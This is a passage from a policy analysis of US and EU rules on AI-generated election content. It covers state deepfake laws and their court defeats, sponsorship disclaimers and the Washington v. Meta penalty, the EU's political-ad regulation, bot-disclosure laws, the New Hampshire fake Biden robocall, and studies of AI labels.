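The Section 230 ruling was based on what the state required platforms to do, so changing a law's target from falsity to mechanism wouldn't avoid it. A state law that ordered platforms to take down users' posts because bots had written them would face the same objection.

Less detail is available on Hawaii. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the Hawaii and California laws fell because they failed to exempt satire. That is not quite right about California, because AB 2839 exempted satire if the satirist added a label.

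Judge Susan Watters held that Montana's AI campaign ad law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The commissioner's promise to drop the complaints did not end the case. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order cleared the committee to run the ads it had planned for the general election. The ruling is preliminary and rests on the committee's likelihood of winning.

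Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend Minnesota's ban, without deciding that it was constitutional. The court refused because state representative Mary Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for the suspension.

The injunctions against AB 2839 and the Montana law protect only the people who sued, so the states can still enforce both laws against everyone else. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricts injunctions covering people outside the case. California has appealed both of its losses, and the appeals were pending when Legal Theory Blog published the abstract in October 2026.

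Huang and Liu conclude that most of the existing statutes will fail under free-speech doctrine. They may be right, but they are predicting outcomes in some thirty states from rulings in three. They also argue, independently of the rulings, that tools such as hidden watermarks, software that detects machine-written text, and provenance records attached to a file cannot reliably identify AI-generated election material at scale. They would move duties from speakers to distributors and intermediaries, though they concede that this carries its own constitutional risks. The ruling on AB 2655 suggests a state that tried this would also have trouble with Section 230.

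### Labels that depend on deception

Many state labeling laws combine the two kinds of rule. A label is a typical way to regulate mechanism because it tells people how the content was made, but these laws require one only if the content is deceptive. Louisiana's 2026 law, for instance, requires an AI warning on certain ads that falsely depict a candidate, so anyone enforcing it must first decide whether the depiction is false.

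People describe these laws very differently. Lutey wrote that Montana prohibits the use of AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. The law's main sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said in KTVQ's *A Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* that it "just requires disclosure". Both descriptions are partly right, because an ad that would be illegal without the disclosure is legal with it.

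Montana's labeling requirement did not keep a judge from finding its deepfake law likely unconstitutional. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement applied to negative ads with AI-generated content, which probably explains why the judge saw viewpoint discrimination. A campaign could use AI to make its own candidate look younger without labeling the ad.

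California's label requirement also failed. The state compared it to campaign-finance disclosures, which face an easier constitutional test. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law required satirists to add words to their creative work. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez thought the remaining rule would make little sense, since it would label satire but not fakes made to deceive.

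Hybrids therefore had the legal weaknesses of a falsity rule but gave voters only the modest protection of a label. Kansas Press Association describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warning labels on misleading AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims. Labels that said only that the content was AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. In another study, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, so a label can also cast doubt on true statements.

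A legislature could avoid the viewpoint problem by requiring the same label on every AI-made political ad, whether it attacks or flatters and whether or not it deceives. That would be a mechanism rule, but it would single out political ads, so a court might still call it content-based.

### Penalties and the 2026 midterms

A violation can bring up to two years in prison in Louisiana and up to five in Maryland. But in California, Kohls sued on the day the governor signed the law, and in Montana, the complaints ended with the commissioner's promise to dismiss them, so neither lawsuit was about a penalty the state had already collected.

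The best-known penalty for an election deepfake came under rules against faking the number that a call comes from. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got phone calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, recount what followed. Prosecutors charged the consultant responsible under state laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the laws didn't fit, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. The Federal Communications Commission, meanwhile, fined him $6 million under its caller-number rules, which it could apply without a law on the truth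 of political messages.

By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI in the 2026 midterms, according to the Kansas Press Association. Campaigns and groups had spent nearly $80 million on them, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. The unlabeled ads weren't necessarily illegal, because the count includes harmless uses of AI and some states have no disclosure rule. Louisiana has a law, but it excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake video of someone running for Congress needs no warning there.

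The ads ranged from obvious fantasy to fabrication. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) mentions videos of Spencer Pratt saving Los Angeles as Batman, and deepfakes showing the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romantic relationship with two Democratic colleagues. In July, *AI regulations do little to change what people see* (Jackson, 2026) raised doubts about whether the rules in Michigan and other states would make much difference to voters. The September figures support those doubts, although they don't show how many more deceptive ads would have run without the laws.

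### Where falsity rules work

Governments can still punish some kinds of false speech. Courts have long allowed laws against fraud, defamation and false advertising, which have limits that the deepfake laws lacked. A defamation case needs a victim whose reputation was damaged by the false statement, and a politician who sues must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. False advertising laws concern claims about a product that someone can test.

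One can also reasonably argue that a deepfake is worse than an ordinary lie. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* compares it to forcing a person to say or do something on video. A deepfake wrongs the person depicted as well as the audience, and it is closer to defamation than to a misleading claim about taxes.

Powers Gardner and Cleland base their case for falsity rules on these older categories. They want laws against a few kinds of conduct that do concrete harm: lies about when, where and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or election officials, invented endorsements, and concealment of who paid for a message. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The laws would apply only shortly before an election and mainly to campaigns, committees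 and paid consultants, and they would protect satire and news reporting.

Powers Gardner and Cleland take a 2019 Texas law as their model. It covers a fabricated video of a real person doing something that never happened, if someone made it with intent to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result, and distributed it within 30 days of an election. The law is still on the books, but that is weak evidence that it is constitutional. They acknowledge that it hasn't faced a challenge like the one in California, and that a Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision of the same statute.

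The case for banning false content is strongest for lies about voting procedure. An official can check a polling date without taking a political position, and a voter who turns up a day late loses her vote whichever party she supports. Mendez himself suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Maryland requires its top election administrator to publicly correct such misinformation when it is credibly reported, and lets the administrator ask a court to order its removal, though not from online services that host other people's posts.

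However, narrow rules do not cover most political falsehoods, including inaccurate claims like those chatbots made about political issues in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

Powers Gardner and Cleland also object to laws that target AI specifically, because a liar can switch to a tool the law doesn't mention and a broad definition of AI may cover ordinary photo editing. They propose that conduct that is lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it. This is a good argument against banning synthetic video. It works less well against requiring chatbots to identify themselves, because that rule forbids hiding that one is a machine, which a human volunteer can't do.

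Their own list of harms also goes beyond falsity, because it includes hiding who paid for a message.

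## Concealed sponsorship: who paid for the message

To enforce a sponsorship rule, an official has to show that someone paid for a message and that the message didn't name them. Invoices and contracts can prove both. The United States and the European Union both have such rules for political advertising. The rules work best when a campaign pays a company that openly sells political ads, and much less well when the money goes through other channels or the company decides not to sell political ads.

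### The federal disclaimer

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign-finance law in elections for Congress and the presidency. According to the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, a political committee must identify itself on any "public communication". The term covers broadcast and newspaper ads, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and messages that someone pays to place or promote on another person's website, app or device. A group independent of the candidate must give its full name and an address, phone number or website, and say that no candidate authorised the ad. Online, people must be able to read this without clicking. But if the full text would fill more than a quarter of the ad, the advertiser can name the payer in the ad and put the rest one click away.

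A texting chatbot fits these categories poorly. Mass mailings and phone banks count only if they involve more than 500 "substantially similar" mailings or calls within 30 days. A campaign may send every voter the same opening text, but a chatbot that writes a new answer for each voter might never send the same reply twice. The FEC's list doesn't mention text messages, though a campaign that pays a vendor to send them is arguably placing them on voters' devices for a fee. These federal rules would not have applied to the chatbot in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, because state law governs state elections.

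The FEC's sponsorship rules treat an AI-made campaign ad like any other. The payer must identify itself in the ad but needn't disclose how the ad was made. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules on AI in campaign ads. Instead it issued an interpretation confirming that an existing falsity rule, the ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party, applies whatever technology the impostor uses.

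### Paying the person instead of the platform

In 2022 the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi posted a video teasing Mehmet Oz, a Senate candidate in Pennsylvania, for having moved there from New Jersey. The campaign of his opponent, John Fetterman, had paid her to make it, but the video didn't disclose this and looked like a spontaneous joke. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours stricter campaign-finance rules, uses the video to introduce what it calls the influencer loophole in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025).

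The FEC updated its internet rules in March 2023, and in a further revision the following winter it said that its definitions do not apply when a committee pays an individual to create or share political content for that individual's own followers. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) described the distinction while the rule was still a draft. An influencer's post needs a disclaimer if a campaign pays Instagram to show it to more people, but not if the campaign pays only the influencer. The exemption would presumably also cover a campaign that paid the owner of a popular AI-generated character.

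The FEC's reasoning dates from 2006, when it was considering paid bloggers. Campaigns already reported their payments to the public, and the commissioners thought it unfair to demand more of bloggers than of others who took campaign money. Campaign Legal Center replies that the reports no longer show who got paid. The Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million in payments to an influencer-marketing agency, but the agency doesn't appear to publish the names of the influencers it hires, so voters couldn't find out whether a particular post was part of that spending. In 2025 a group reportedly offered Democratic influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that forbade them to reveal the arrangement.

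An influencer who posts about climate policy told the Washington Post that his decision to disclose depends partly on whether he would have made the post without any incentive. Payment doesn't prove that an opinion is insincere, but a follower can't judge that for herself unless she knows about the payment. An influencer who discloses it can still explain that he agrees with every word.

When the centre petitioned the FEC, the agency could not grant the petition because it had only two commissioners and needs four of its six to act. Garrett (2025), writing for the Congressional Research Service, explained that without a quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. In April 2026 the FEC's chair, Shana Broussard, appealed for new members in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*: "Optimally, the Commission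 should have six commissioners, but we'll take four" (Broussard, 2026).

By 7 December 2026, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) had lacked a quorum for 19 months, its longest period without one, which covered most of the midterm campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two nominees who would restore the quorum. Their arrival would make enforcement possible but not likely, because even a full commission often splits along party lines and takes no action.

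### Washington State against Meta

States can enforce their own sponsorship laws while the FEC is out of action, and Washington State has gone furthest. Its law imposes duties on companies that sell political ads as well as on the buyers. A seller must keep records of each political ad and show them to anyone who asks, within two business days if the request is electronic and the records aren't already online. The records must include who paid, how much, which audience the ad targeted and reached, and how many times it appeared. They must also list any AI tools the seller supplied to make synthetic media for the ad.

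Three members of the public made 12 requests to Meta, and Meta didn't give them everything the law required. Its public Ad Library, a searchable archive of political ads, gave costs and audience sizes only as ranges or percentages, and left out sponsors' street addresses and the audiences they had targeted. The state sued in 2020, and in 2022 a judge ruled against Meta without a trial because Meta didn't dispute that its responses had broken the disclosure law.

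The judge counted every ad covered by every request as a separate violation, for a total of 822, and applied the maximum penalty of $10,000 to each. He tripled the total to $24.66 million because he found the violations intentional. Legal costs added $10.52 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) calls it probably the largest campaign-finance penalty in American history.

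The Washington Supreme Court split three ways on Meta's appeal in *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Six of the nine justices held that the law did not violate Meta's freedom of speech, though they disagreed about how strictly to test it. The other three wanted a trial court to examine how heavily the law burdened Meta. Three justices would have upheld the penalty, three would have counted each ad once, however many people asked about it, and three thought the sum unconstitutionally excessive. The penalty stood because there was no majority for changing it.

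Meta asked the US Supreme Court to take the case on 13 November 2026. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Clement, Murphy and colleagues (2026) argue for Meta that Washington's law makes carrying political ads financially irrational, so Meta, Google and others have stopped carrying them there. They point out that only three people asked Meta for records between 2018 and 2021, and that a federal appeals court struck down a similar Maryland law in *Washington Post v. McManus*. Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that a state judge has paused the order requiring Meta to comply fully while the Supreme Court considers the petition.

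The number of requests is weak evidence that the records are useless, since one reporter who obtains them can inform thousands of readers. The argument about withdrawal is stronger. In December 2018, shortly after an earlier $200,000 penalty, Meta announced that it would no longer accept ads about Washington's candidates and ballot measures. Voters lost an official market for these ads, but the ads kept appearing on Meta's services.

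The case also shows that enforcement can be slow even when the question of fact is easy. Six years after the state sued, Meta was still under no enforceable order to comply, although nobody had to establish whether an ad was true or whether Meta had broken the disclosure law.

### What the European regulation asks of sponsors

The TTPA, the EU's regulation on political advertising, covers more kinds of message than the American rules. According to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, a message counts as political advertising if it comes from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or from someone acting on that actor's behalf, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. A message also counts if it is both "liable and designed" to influence an election, people's voting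 behaviour, or the making of a law or regulation, so one that sways voters unintentionally does not meet this second test.

The message must also be of a kind that people normally pay for, produce in-house or run as part of a political advertising campaign. Payment includes benefits such as travel or free accommodation. The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, content under a news organisation's editorial responsibility or volunteering for a party. Influencers who publish paid political messages have the same basic duties as other publishers, including labelling, with some relief for small businesses.

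Several people then share the work of disclosure:

- **The sponsor** must declare that the ad is political and supply accurate information about itself.
- **The publisher** must attach a label showing that the ad is political, who sponsors it, which vote or law it concerns and whether it uses targeting. The label leads to a transparency notice, which also states where the money came from and whether it originated inside the EU.
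- **Advertising firms** must keep their records for seven years, and researchers, journalists, election observers and political opponents can ask for the information.
- **Online publishers** must also put each ad and its notice in a public European repository. The largest platforms have to do this from the moment they publish, and others have 72 hours.

In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may not serve sponsors from outside the EU. The ban covers European companies that foreigners ultimately own or control, but not foreign residents who have the right to vote in that election. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's or advertising firm's annual income or budget, or of its worldwide turnover for the previous year. The regulation sets no minimum, so each country decides how severe its penalties will be.

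Nothing in the TTPA concerns whether an ad is true. An authority that wants to punish a missing label must show that the message was political advertising, that the publisher was responsible for it and that the label was missing or wrong. It doesn't have to show that the message changed anyone's vote. The word "designed" in the definition of political advertising is hard to apply. A charity's paid appeal for cleaner rivers might be ordinary awareness-raising one month and an attempt to influence legislation the next, when parliament takes up a water bill.

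Sponsorship law also requires some truthfulness, though only about who is speaking. A sponsor who gives a false name breaks the TTPA even if the rest of the ad is accurate. But an official can check a name against a company register more easily than they can check a claim about immigration.

### The platforms leave

Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU before the TTPA took full effect in October 2025. Google complained that the TTPA's definition of political advertising could cover ads on so many issues that they would be "difficult to reliably identify at scale". Critics suspected that a company with Google's resources could manage it. Google had run a political-ads policy in Europe for years, but had applied it only to a narrow group of election ads, so its experience didn't show that it could identify issue ads too.

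Google's complaint that the definition is too broad deserves more sympathy than its critics gave it. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that civil-society groups share the complaint and fear that the definition will hamper ordinary advocacy. The European Commission published its guidelines on applying the regulation only two days before most of the rules took effect, and even with them, the criteria for issue ads are rather ad hoc. One proposal is for each country to list, before an election, the topics that count as political, but a governing party could abuse such a list.

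Money probably mattered more than the wording. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, political parties across the 27 member states spent about €9 million on Facebook and Instagram ads for the 2024 European elections. A fine of 6% of worldwide turnover could cost either company billions, so leaving makes business sense even if the company could classify nearly every ad correctly. A definition limited to elections would lower the risk, but it would also let a company campaign against a pending law without being named in its ads.

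The withdrawal also reduced transparency because Google removed seven years of EU political ads from its public archive. In May 2026, the Commission had still not set up the European repository that was supposed to provide a better archive.

National enforcement has been uneven. Ireland split enforcement among its electoral commission, media regulator and data-protection authority, and allowed daily fines of up to €1,000 for continuing breaches. Hungary had no working TTPA authority when it held a parliamentary election in April 2026. No country appears to have announced a fine under the regulation in its first fourteen months.

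### The Hungarian election

*Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe, 2026) collects reports on political advertising during that campaign. The most persistent advertiser it describes was a movement linked to Megafon, a pro-government influencer organisation. Between Meta's ban in October 2025 and late March 2026, the movement launched 183 political ads on Meta's services, at an estimated cost of at least €200,000. Meta eventually classed 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences. When Meta took an ad down, the movement resubmitted it with slight changes. Meta removed many ads, but there is no sign that it took effective action against the advertiser.

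In a second case, someone created a Facebook profile on 30 March under a false identity, using the name Spingler Károly and a photograph of a Russian businessman. Within days the profile had run at least 34 ads supporting the government or attacking Tisza, the main opposition party, for about €5,000. Meta removed many of them, but at least 6.8 million users had already seen them, according to the report. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, so that figure may add up the audiences of separate ads and count many people more than once, but €5,000 still bought a lot of exposure.

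Other pages posed as opposition pages and used AI-generated videos to promote candidates of two smaller opposition parties against Tisza's candidate in one Budapest-area constituency. Both parties denied any connection. Such a video could mislead voters about its sponsor without saying anything false about a candidate, and it could split the opposition vote just by praising an opposition candidate.

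The Civil Liberties Union for Europe concludes that the platforms' bans did not reduce attempts to influence voters online, but moved them into less visible channels. Its cases show that sponsors got round the bans, but not that the number of attempts stayed the same, because the report has no comparable count from before October 2025. The report also relies on journalists and a Hungarian research institute, who could examine Meta far more easily than TikTok or YouTube. The shortage of known cases on those two services may mean that they enforced their bans well, or that outsiders couldn't see the breaches.

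The report does support a narrower conclusion about the law, which is that a label works only if someone checks the name on it. Under the TTPA, the process starts with the sponsor declaring who it is and what it is buying, but the sponsors in Hungary who most wanted to hide had no reason to declare anything. Meta's ban gave them a further reason not to, since an honest declaration would have stopped the ad from running.

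### Commercial sponsors and advertising inside chatbots

American law has stricter disclosure rules for paid endorsements of products than for paid endorsements of political candidates. Under the Endorsement Guides, which the Federal Trade Commission revised in 2023, people who recommend a product must clearly disclose any "material connection" with the seller that their audience wouldn't expect, such as a fee or free goods. The guides also cover endorsers who only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. The commission treats a missing disclosure as deception. It must show that knowing about the connection would matter to consumers, but not that the praise was false.

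In the EU, the DSA requires the largest platforms to keep searchable archives of all their ads, commercial ones included. In May 2025 the European Commission provisionally found TikTok's archive inadequate, and that December it made TikTok's promises to improve it legally binding. TikTok agreed to show each ad as users saw it, including its links, to update the archive within 24 hours, and to reveal advertisers' targeting criteria. These commitments make declared ads easier to study but do little about influencers who take money without saying so. For that reason, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wants the Digital Fairness Act to address paid political influencing.

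Advertising can be less conspicuous in a chatbot than in a social media feed. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not show them near political topics. It also said that advertisers would not influence the answers. Users can see whether an ad is labeled, but it is much harder for them to tell whether an advertiser has influenced an answer, because a slightly more favorable description of one brand of running shoe looks like any other opinion.

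Users seem to miss advertising that appears within an answer. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use one of three chatbots: one without ads, one that put targeted product placements in its answers without a label, and one that labelled them. People struggled to detect the placements, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. The study was small and dealt with products, so it doesn't show how voters would react to a sponsored political answer. But it is a good reason to require a label next to the sponsored sentence, since a general notice in the terms of service wouldn't help people who can't spot the ad themselves.

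### When nobody buys anything

All these rules apply only when someone pays, or at least when a sponsor does work that others would charge for. The table compares how the American and European political rules treat a message as the payment becomes harder for the public to see.

| Who does the work | US federal disclaimer | TTPA label |
|---|---|---|
| A platform paid to run an ad | Required | Required |
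| An influencer paid to post to her own followers | Not required | Required |
| A party's staff, who build a public chatbot for its website | Required on the party committee's website | In-house work can count |
| An unpaid volunteer, who posts messages written by a free AI model | Not required | Not required |

The exemption for volunteers made sense when a volunteer could write only so many letters. One person can now use a free model to write thousands of different messages and post them from free accounts. Nobody has bought an ad, so there is no payer to name. Lawmakers could extend sponsorship duties to individuals who post a lot about politics, but that would require private citizens to register their opinions. Rules on the number of fake accounts fit better because they apply whether or not the person behind the accounts spent any money.

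A model's owner can slant its answers without any outside sponsor. Suppose an AI company would benefit if one candidate won, and instructs its chatbot to describe that candidate a little more favourably. The company doesn't pay a publisher or take money from an advertiser. The FEC's online rule covers messages that someone pays to place on another person's website or device, so it doesn't obviously apply to a company that changes its own product. Velez and colleagues also needed no sponsor for their secret steering, because they ran the chatbot themselves.

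The TTPA is more likely to cover this, because in-house work can count as political advertising and the message need not come from a party. An authority would still have to prove that the company designed the answers to influence the vote. The company could reply that it was correcting a bias or that the slant came from the training data, and it would hold most of the evidence. In an ordinary advertising case, an invoice would settle the matter. The nearest equivalent here is the instruction itself, which none of the sponsorship rules requires a company to publish.

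## Undisclosed automation: whether a machine is speaking

A duty to disclose automation can apply even when nobody has paid for anything. Most sponsorship rules don't cover a volunteer using a free AI model or a company that slants its own chatbot, but a law can require both to disclose that a machine is speaking. California forbids hiding this fact for certain deceptive purposes. The European Union requires disclosure whatever the purpose, and US telephone law requires callers to get the listener's consent before calling with an artificial voice.

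| Rule | What someone enforcing it must prove | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Intent to mislead about being a machine, in order to deceive someone about the message and win a sale or a vote | California's Attorney General |
| Article 50 of the AI Act, on chatbots | No notice, where it wasn't obvious that the speaker was a machine | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
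| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | An artificial or prerecorded voice, and no consent | Federal and state officials, and the people who got the call |

### California's bot law

SB 1001, the California law François used as her example of a behaviour rule, took effect in July 2019. Most of what a prosecutor must prove under it concerns the operator's state of mind, as the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* shows. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

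The best evidence of such intentions would be in a campaign's internal messages, which a prosecutor has little reason to demand until someone suspects a bot. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, SB 1001 doesn't let voters or other private individuals sue, but the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law. The firm also points out that an operator often can't tell whether the person talking to its bot is in California.

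SB 1001 appears to have led to no public enforcement action in more than seven years, though officials may have settled complaints privately. The law may have led some companies to label their bots, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

In 2025 a California legislator, Lori Wilson, tried to remove the intent test. Her bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), would have required a bot to identify itself at the start of any conversation, whatever the subject, and to answer truthfully if asked whether it was human. The bill would have applied only to bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Local prosecutors could have enforced it alongside the Attorney General.

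The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that requiring harmless bots to disclose themselves served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The committee thought both points debatable, since a bot could still talk about anything once it had disclosed what it was. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records.

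California adopted a simpler test for one kind of chatbot. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, whatever the operator intended. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) adds that private individuals can sue under this law. A chatbot that texts voters for a campaign probably isn't a companion chatbot, so the weaker duty applies to it instead of this stricter one.

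### Notice under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots in the EU to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An authority doesn't have to show that the chatbot made a false statement, that its provider meant to deceive or that anyone changed their mind. The European Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

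Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, sets out the duties that concern content. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that other software can detect it, for example with metadata or an invisible watermark. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must likewise disclose that AI wrote it, but the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. A party that uses AI to write its leaflets can therefore avoid the label by having a staff member check and approve them.

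The grace period covered only the machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. It ended on 2 December. There was no grace period for the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the marking and labelling duties. It requires several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). More than 180 organisations had signed when the duties began, and the European Commission (2026) counted 266 by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part for providers. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, was not on the list, and neither were the leading Chinese developers of open models. The 219 signatories of the part for users are mostly media outlets, advertising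 agencies and small firms, and no political party appears to be among them. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

Signatures measure willingness to comply but are weak evidence of whether voters get notice. Enforcement has barely started. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, and would normally be responsible for a campaign chatbot that a small vendor built on another company's model. The Commission warns that effective enforcement depends on countries appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.

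The AI Office can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it prefers to begin with private talks with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and these may leave little public record of the first year.

### Consent on the telephone

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calling a home with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies. Requiring consent protects the listener more than requiring notice, because the listener decides before the message arrives.

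On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling allows such voices in robocalls with the recipient's consent, although the FCC (2024) announced that it had made them illegal. Inside Global Tech (2024) explains that the ruling also covers calls in which a live agent controls the artificial voice.

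The ruling applies to voices, so it doesn't protect against a chatbot that only writes. Later in 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed to define AI-generated calls and write new rules for them, including a disclosure requirement, but no final rule seems to have followed. By October 2025 it was instead proposing to simplify or drop several telephone rules, as Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes. One proposal would change the requirement that prerecorded messages give a phone number.

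### The fake Biden call

The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 led to proceedings under nearly every kind of rule that might apply, so it allows a rough comparison of those rules. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in which Joe Biden told Democrats to "save" their vote for November, and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to produce the voice. The magician used ElevenLabs' software. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. A contractor made 9,581 calls on a Sunday evening, two days before the primary.

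Kramer was fined $6 million under a caller-number rule that he would have broken even if a human impressionist had voiced the call. The content of the call still mattered, because a violation requires intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) cites the fake voice and the message as part of the evidence of that intent.

Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. The FCC had first sought $2 million, according to WBUR (2024).

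A jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI: "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic group, and three voters had meanwhile sued Kramer. All three had realised that the caller wasn't Biden and had still voted, so they could not have won under a rule that required proof of a changed decision. Under the consent rule, they only had to show that they had received a call with an artificial or prerecorded voice without agreeing to it. Kramer was liable even though his contractors did the dialling.

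The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) set damages at $500 per voter under the telephone act and $2,000 under two state laws. One state law requires recorded political messages to name who is behind them and who paid, and the other forbids misrepresenting where a political call comes from. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the total to $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. She also explained that the acquittal made no difference because these were different laws with a lower burden of proof.

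In November 2025 the court entered judgment for the plaintiffs on all four claims, including voter intimidation under the Voting Rights Act. The League of Women Voters said the judgment permanently barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI robocalls in any US election. A few days later, Ramer (2025) reported in *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* that Kramer said he wouldn't pay the three voters.

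Kramer has also refused to pay his FCC fine, and he may never have to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that an FCC fine doesn't bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case. The telephone company, which depends on the FCC for its business, is the only party known to have accepted a large penalty.

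The outcomes don't show that the mechanism rules work better than the election crimes, because Kramer contested only the criminal charges. He gave the FCC no substantive answer and never appeared in the civil case, so nobody tested those claims against a good defence. The case is also weak evidence for rules on AI voices in particular, because his message was a recording and the telephone act would have covered it without the FCC's ruling. That ruling matters more for systems that hold a live conversation, since their replies are artificial but not prerecorded.

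### What a label does to persuasion

Supporters of disclosure often assume that people will discount a message once they know a machine wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another was told, falsely, that a human policy expert had, and the third was told nothing about the author.

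The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI made almost no difference compared with leaving them unlabelled. The estimated difference was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more). This is the relevant comparison for a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry no label. Even if labelling reduced persuasion by the full 1.7 points, it would remove less than a fifth of the messages' effect.

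Claiming a human author may make a message slightly more persuasive. The version labeled as human-written did 1.0 points better than the version labeled as AI-written, a difference that could easily be chance. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who didn't believe the label, the difference was 1.8 points, close to the usual threshold for significance. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

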